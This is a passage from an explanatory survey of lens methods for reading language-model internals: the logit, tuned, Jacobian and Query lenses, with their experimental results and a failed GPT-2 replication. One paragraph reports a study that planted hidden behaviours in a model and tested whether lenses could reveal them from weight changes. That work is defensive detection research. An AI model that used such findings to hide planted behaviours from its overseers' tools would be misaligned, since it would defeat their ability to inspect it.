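Drift affects the logit lens much more in some models than in others. The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers, much like the early features whose token lists contain the words they detect. The lens also favoured certain tokens regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

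The tuned lens had much less of this bias and predicted the next token better. Directions that strongly affected its readings also tended to affect the model's output when Belrose and colleagues ablated them.

The tuned lens is trained only to match the model's final prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, using prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the model onwards, while "Mars" ranked lower, if it appeared at all. The researchers describe this as skipping ahead to the output. For two of the six sets of prompts, they read the state at a full stop or line break, where the next token reveals little about the concept, and the tuned lens recovered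 almost none of the intermediate steps.

A trained map can also learn correlations that play no part in the model's computation. Suppose a feature for capital letters usually fires together with a feature for names, and later layers use only the name feature. A map trained to predict the output could still learn to turn the capital-letter feature into a list of names.

The tuned lens seems to offer even less for early directions. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, A was close to the identity matrix, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b. Since b is the same for every input, it gives no information about a particular direction. Without b, an early feature's token list would be nearly the same as the one from direct projection.

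### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gets its matrix by measuring how later layers respond to small changes. On a single prompt, the product of Jacobians derived earlier gives this response. The J-lens averages the response over many prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the state after layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the final state at position t′, where t′ is t or a later position. The average is over t, t′, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. The lens decodes a state h as U · norm(J_ℓ · h), and U · J_ℓ · v gives the token scores for a fixed direction v.

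Because the average includes later positions, it also captures what attention heads carry forward from an early component, which the direct projection leaves out.

The J-lens did better than both other lenses on all six sets of prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step factual questions and larger on tasks such as planning a rhyme. On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens's direction for the intermediate step from the model changed its output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction for that step.

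The researchers also swapped intermediate steps. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, but it answered 6 when they replaced the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant". Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The correction makes little difference in late layers, because J_ℓ approaches the identity matrix there. The J-lens and logit-lens directions for the same token were nearly perpendicular in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Their cosine similarity then rose to about 0.7 a little past the middle of the model and approached 1 in the last few layers.

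The J-lens works worst in the early layers, where the direct projection most needs correcting. In roughly the first third of the model, its readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. In these layers, the directions for different tokens also fall within a small part of the available space, so the lists for different features probably can't differ much. The researchers don't know whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or hold it in a form that the lens misses.

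The noisy range may vary between models, since Zahedi and colleagues got useful J-lens readings as early as layer 7 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B.

### Reporting a concept and using it

The J-lens assigns every token a direction, but much of what a model represents about a concept may lie outside these directions. To measure this, the researchers recorded Sonnet 4.5's state just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average state for a set of other concepts. They then approximated the resulting vector with a positive combination of 16 J-lens directions, which accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

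Next they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced either the token-readable part of the vector for its choice or the remainder with the same part of another item's vector, scaled to the same size. Swapping the readable part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping the J-lens directions themselves succeeded 88% of the time.

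A part with little variance can therefore have most of the effect on the model's output. However, the test is biased toward the readable part, because the J-lens selects directions that raise word scores and the experiment counts a success when a word's score goes up. The other 93% of the vector might have large effects that this test doesn't measure.

One experiment suggests that changing a J-lens direction can affect a model's answers about a text without affecting how it continues the text. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

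Another experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. While the model was continuing such a text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently tracked the length in both cases, but used a form that the lens could read only when it was asked for the length.

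The division was less sharp for two-step questions. Swapping the readable part of the intermediate concept changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the readable directions in later layers.

The features that don't align with J-lens directions mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, as many early features probably do. A J-lens list for such a feature could look like noise even if the model uses the feature in every sentence.

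### Query Lens

Lee and colleagues apply the Jacobian correction to single features, including the layer-1 feature whose list changed from "theless" to "Everest". Their method, Query Lens, computes Jacobians from the model's states on about 33,000 tokens of ordinary text. It carries one feature's vector through the later layers, so it doesn't need to build the whole matrix. The lists don't depend much on which text is used. In GPT-2 small, lists from three separate samples shared 89% of all the tokens that appeared on any of them.

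The corrected lists are usually easier to interpret. For a feature in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the direct projection gives "soDeliveryDate", "Haram", "SCP" and "biologist", while Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation", "WWF" and "zoo". When a language model rated how well each list fits a single theme, Query Lens averaged 6.0 out of 10 for GPT-2 small and the direct projection averaged 4.9. But a coherent list can still be wrong, so Lee and colleagues also tested the lists by intervening on the features.

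They gave the model 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and turned each feature up to two different strengths. They then found the 25 tokens whose rank among all possible next tokens rose the most on average. The output score is the share of these tokens that a method had put on its own list of 25:

output score = (tokens on both lists) / 25

Arad and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, based on the probability of a single listed token. The table gives average scores for features from four models. Two of its rows use measured logit changes instead of a projection.

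| Source of the list | GPT-2 small | Gemma-3-270M | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct projection | 12.6% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| Tuned lens | 12.0% | 5.4% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Query Lens | 15.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Logit changes with the feature turned up, best of three settings | 13.6% | 9.7% | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Logit changes between the feature removed and its normal value | 5.7% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 6.2% |

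Query Lens came first in all four models, though its lead over direct projection was small in the last two. The tuned lens did no better than direct projection. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained on whole states, which combine many features and look quite different from a single feature's vector.

All the scores are low. On GPT-2 small, Query Lens found fewer than four of the 25 tokens, and direct projection found about three. Choosing 25 tokens at random would find about 0.05% of them, so the lists contain information about a feature's effects, but they miss most of the tokens that rise.

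The measure may explain part of this. It counts places gained in a ranking of the whole vocabulary, so a token that rises from 40,000th to 10,000th place counts for far more than one that rises from 50th to first, even though the second change matters much more for what the model writes. A method could therefore score badly because it misses tokens that the model would never produce.

The benefit of the correction depends on depth. Lee and colleagues compared the direct projection with two corrections in Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers. The simpler one includes only paths through a single later block, and the full one includes paths through any number of blocks.

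| Layer of the feature | Direct projection | Single-block paths added | All paths added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

At layer 7, the correction raised the score more than fourfold, but only to about one token in 25. At layer 22, it lowered the score slightly. So the correction helps most with early features, but the token lists it produces for them are still much less accurate than those from direct projection of a late feature.

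Relative gains could also be large for transcoder features. In Qwen3-4B, the score rose from 1.3% with direct projection to 6.9% with Query Lens. Turning the features up and recording the logits scored slightly higher, at 7.5%.

Correcting for later layers doesn't show whether a token list describes a feature's input or its output. In GPT-2 small, the tokens that activated a feature most strongly were on its Query Lens list 26% of the time, compared with 12% for direct projection. Lee and colleagues offer a separate version for inputs, which starts from the encoder vector and works back through the earlier layers to the token embeddings. This version raised the figure to 39%. It is more accurate for early features because it crosses fewer layers.

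Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer reads features through its own small set of directions. They fitted linear maps from features in one layer of GPT-2 small to the responses of a later layer, and limited each map to 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. On a scale from 0 to 1, maps to the same later layer overlapped by 0.57 on average, and maps to different layers by 0.15. But they compared the directions in which the layers respond, so the result could simply mean that each layer tends to write in its own directions, whichever ones it reads.

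### What one list for every prompt leaves out

A later layer may respond to the same vector in opposite ways on different prompts. In the three-token example, suppose the later block adds 2 to C's logit on half of all prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half. The average effect on C is zero, so a list based on the average would make the component look irrelevant to C, even though it changes C's logit by 2 on every prompt.

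Lee and colleagues measured how much this kind of variation matters in Gemma-3-1B. If g is the corrected vector in one context and μ is its average over contexts, then

relative variance = average of |g − μ|² / average of |g|²

A value of 0 means the effect is the same in every context, and a value near 1 means the effects in different contexts have almost nothing in common. With all paths included, the value was 0.20 for features in layer 22 but 0.89 for features in layer 7. For the layer 7 features, the part of the effect that stays the same across contexts therefore accounted for only about 11% of the effect's average squared length.

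Keeping only single-block paths reduced the figure for layer 7 to 0.32 without lowering the output score. The longer paths seem to add more variation than usable information, at least for a single list. Lee and colleagues also estimated that choosing the best of the three methods for each feature would add 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the layer. They leave open how to make that choice without already knowing which method is best.

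The text used for fitting can matter too, as He and colleagues' English and Chinese lenses showed.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried the J-lens on another kind of fixed direction. They planted hidden behaviours in a language model, found the directions in which its weights had changed most, and checked where words for the hidden behaviour ranked in each direction's list of tokens. In 10 of 12 tests, the J-lens gave a better median rank across layers than the direct projection did. But it rarely improved the ranking that combined all the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

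A newer version, the J++-lens, improved the combined ranking in all 12 tests. It sorts a layer's states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and gives less weight to clusters with incoherent readings. The weights come from tasks with known intermediate steps, so the lens depends on choosing suitable tasks. It still produces one matrix per layer, so it can't represent an effect that changes sign between prompts.

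Query Lens and the J-lens also rely on slopes, which can mispredict the effect of a full ablation, as in the earlier threshold example. Sparse features make this problem worse because they are inactive on nearly all ordinary text, so the slope there describes the effect of adding a little of an absent feature. Calculating the slope on prompts that activate the feature, or ablating it on those prompts, is a better way to find out what it does there.

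Lists based on removing features scored lowest in the comparison of four models, perhaps because most features were inactive in the sampled text and removing them changed nothing. The output score also measures the effect of turning a feature up, which favours methods that estimate that effect. These scores therefore give little indication of how well Query Lens would predict the effect of an ablation.

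### Why the Jacobian lens struggles in early layers

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical account of the J-lens. They compare the average Jacobian with the slope that ordinary linear regression would give when predicting y, the average of the present and later final states, from the current state h. An identity due to the statistician Charles Stein makes the two equal if the states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions):

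average Jacobian = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Cov(y, h) records how y and h vary together, and Cov(h) records how the entries of h vary with one another.

Whether a function's average slope matches the slope of its best-fitting line can depend on how the inputs are distributed. For y = x³, both slopes are 3 if x follows a standard normal distribution. If x is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the line through the two points has a slope of 1.

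The J-lens therefore has two sources of error as a summary of what later layers do. Any linear map misses the nonlinear parts of the computation, and the average Jacobian may not be the best linear map when the states aren't Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors were larger for layers further from the output. This could explain the noisy early readings, but the early layers may also contain little to read.

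The J-lens is a causal method, but it would also be a regression, like lenses trained to predict, if the states were Gaussian and the final states depended on h alone. In a real model, the final states also depend on the rest of the prompt, which is correlated with h. A regression therefore attributes some of the effect of the rest of the prompt to h, whereas a Jacobian holds it fixed.

Yan and colleagues also measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions to see which positions contribute most to the average. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a close neighbour. Others involved a few positions that either influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. The lens would barely reflect an early component that works through any other pair.

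Building the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs made it somewhat better at showing intermediate steps. Averaged over six tasks, the number of layer-and-position combinations with the right concept in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1. The effect varied by task, with a slight fall on two-step questions. Using only the strongest 1% lowered the average to 16.5. Yan and colleagues say the work is still in progress.

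### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2 had poor results. On a set of 60 prompts, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at ranking the model's own top next token highly, at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens kept it within about the top 43.

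A coding error seems unlikely. With the identity matrix in place of J_ℓ, the replicator's code gave exactly the same output as the logit lens, and its derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the real network. The amount of text was probably not the main problem either. The first fit used only 30 passages, but refitting the lens on 150 made little difference. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that as few as ten passages were enough to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5.

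The choice of positions mattered much more. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each passage improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the original code skips the first 16 positions because those tokens attract unusual amounts of attention and have atypical states. The J-lens still performed worse at every layer with each setting, but such large changes in rank make any single fit hard to trust.

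The main weakness of the replication is that it tested the J-lens on predicting the next token. The J-lens also came last at this in the original experiments on Sonnet 4.5, behind even the logit lens through most of the model. It is meant to show concepts that the model could put into words, including ones it isn't about to say. The replicator didn't test whether the lens could find known intermediate steps, or whether changing the lens's directions would change the model's answers.

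A second test is harder to dismiss because it should favor the J-lens, which averages over later positions. It measured how well each lens predicted tokens one to five places further on. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically gave these tokens a probability several thousand times lower than the logit lens did. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew with distance for the first few places. At least in these models, the J-lens predicts upcoming text poorly.

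The logit lens predicts text unusually well from GPT-2's whole states, but that is little reason to trust the direct projection of the model's early features. A whole state already contains a developing prediction of the next word, while an early feature's vector may not. On GPT-2 small, Lee and colleagues' Jacobian correction identified the tokens that a feature promotes slightly better than the direct projection did.
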